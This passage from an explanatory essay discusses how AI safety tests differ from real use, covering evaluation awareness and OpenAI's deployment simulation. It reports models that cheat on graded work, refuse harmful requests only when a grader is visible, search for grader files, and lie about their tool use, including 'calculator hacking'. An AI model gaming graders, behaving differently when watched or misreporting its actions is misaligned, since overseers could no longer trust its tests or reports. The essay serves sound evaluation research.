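| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
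| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference | 23 points | 46 points |

The line doubled the difference between the two models, but this was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The result shows how a test could overstate variation between models if one of them reacts to signs of a test and the other doesn't. If all models noticed the test and agreed about what it required, the differences between them would shrink.

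Behaviour that depends on signs of grading can also be undesirable. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks. The model learned to cheat on graded work but behaved no worse than the regular version elsewhere. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers said that its answer would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Testing this model on the same request with and without a visible grader would lead to opposite conclusions about it.

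A model that mistakes real use for a test can show the same effects there. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to distinguish records of tests from those of real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model scored 0.95 on agents' records, where 0.5 is chance, but all nine answered "test" too often. Researchers who rely on what models write may also underestimate how often models recognise tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* investigates models that adjust to a test without mentioning it.

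Evaluation awareness and the agent's own choice of context are separate explanations for a gap between a test and real use. Hiding every sign of a test won't close the gap if the test supplies the wrong files, and letting agents choose from more files won't close it if they are reacting to signs of a test. The two can also combine, since an agent's choices may determine whether it realises it is in a test. Hobbhahn reports that models search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests, and an agent that looks through more of a folder is more likely to find such a file.

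### Continuing conversations from real use

Deployment simulation is an attempt to avoid both artificial contexts and signs of a test by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used it to predict how often a new model would misbehave after its release. It works as follows:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, and keep everything that came before each message.
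2. They delete everything that came after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and label each reply for the known kinds.
5. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared it with "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods applied in 27 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 20 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was correct in 12 and the challenging prompts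 in 7.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that did change. For example, the rate of replies in which the model lied about its use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted 198.

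Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and others begun with GPT-5.4. The same model wrote both sets of replies in the same software, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. That difference alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the software used in the simulation and the software in real use.

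This comes close to measuring the selection part for two successive models, because it keeps the model the same and changes which model's conversations it continues. A factor of 2.5 is substantial, given that nine of the 20 tracked rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. But it also includes changes in what users asked for, which neither model chose. The effect could be much larger for agents that work alone for hours, because most of what they read depends on their own actions.

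### What the simulation still fixes

Deployment simulation replaces the context written by a test designer with one that users and an older model produced. The new model can't influence anything before its reply. If it would have asked a question at the start, it can't receive the answer, and if the older model opened the wrong file, the new one has to continue from there. The simulation also ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, though only in preliminary experiments on chat.

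The new model can call tools within its reply, but something has to supply the results. In a separate test on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, a second model wrote these results. It could consult the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed one real and one simulated continuation to a judge, also a language model. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one in 49.5% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have these aids, the judge made this mistake in 11.6% of cases.

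Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. The simulation therefore has the least information where the new agent's choices differ most from the old one's. The accuracy figures for GPT-5 models also exclude Codex and all conversations with attached files, so they leave out much of the work in which an agent would choose what to read.

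The method reduces signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests. But OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistent tool results can still reveal a simulation, and that newer models are better at detecting these inconsistencies. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

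### When a test overstates variation

Many safety tests use contexts that are rare in real use, because a model seldom misbehaves in ordinary ones. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned that results from deliberately difficult environments were not "directly representative of real-world misbehavior". The challenging prompts illustrate how far apart the two can be. This table compares GPT-5.1 with its successor, GPT-5.2:

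| Kind of disallowed content | Challenging prompts, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | 70.4 to 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Extremism | 0% to 0% | 2.0 to 0.8 |

One set of prompts can overstate one difference between two models, reverse another and miss a third. For hate, the two models differ by 13.8 percentage points on the challenging prompts but by 0.02 points in real use. The relative change is also larger in the test, where the rate fell to about an eighth, than in real use, where it fell to about half. For sexual content, the test shows an improvement, but the problem became more common in real use. For extremism, the test shows no difference, but there is a small one in real use.

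Users' requests set most of the context in these cases, and OpenAI selected the prompts, so the table is evidence about what happens when a test changes how common each context is, but not much about agents' own choices. The same arithmetic applies when a designer forces an agent into situations it would normally avoid. If an agent finds another employee's password in only one run in a thousand, a test that always presents the password will show differences between agents that users would almost never notice.

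Such tests can still be the only practical way to study a rare and serious failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Difficult tests may also help developers improve a model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that when a model did better on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. However, the size of a difference in a difficult test does not show how large the difference is in use.

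Variation in use may also be small because agents have little choice of context. Many companies tell employees which records to consult and in what order, and they can give an agent the same procedure or have the harness load the records. A test with a large, unsorted folder would give the agent more choice than the job does. Even agents that are free to choose may all settle on the same default tool or the top search result. In both cases, a test that assigns a wide variety of contexts can show more variation than users will see.

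### Which version of the claim survives

A test cannot measure variation that comes from choices it doesn't allow or contexts it doesn't include, but the general claim that fixed-context tests understate variation in use is too strong. How much this limit matters differs between the three kinds of variation.

The evidence that fixed-context tests understate variation is strongest for variation between contexts. An agent that fails to find the evidence it needs behaves very differently from one that does, and a test that always supplies the evidence leaves this out. A single score can also miss much of the variation in real use. In the data of Williams and colleagues, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next. Changes in the models' standing instructions or in what users asked may have caused part of this variation,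 so it is not a measure of the agents' own choices.

The argument that fixed-context tests understate variation is stronger for repeated runs, but there is less evidence for it. Small differences in what an agent opens early on can lead to different results later, and a test that gives every run the same material removes those differences. To measure how much variation such a test removes, researchers would need to run the agent repeatedly with free choice of context, then repeatedly in each of the contexts it had reached by itself.

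The claim is least secure for differences between models. The OpenAI comparison found large and unequal gaps between test and use, but it doesn't connect them with what the agents chose, and the challenging prompts often exaggerated differences. In both the OpenAI comparison and *WorkWorlds*, the ranking of the models was more reliable than the size of the differences between them. A company choosing between two agents can therefore trust which one scored higher more than it can trust the size of the lead, provided the test harness is similar to its own.

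Fixed-context tests are most likely to understate variation when an agent in use has a long job, an open-ended request and hundreds of files to choose from, but the test gives it a folder that an expert has already sorted.
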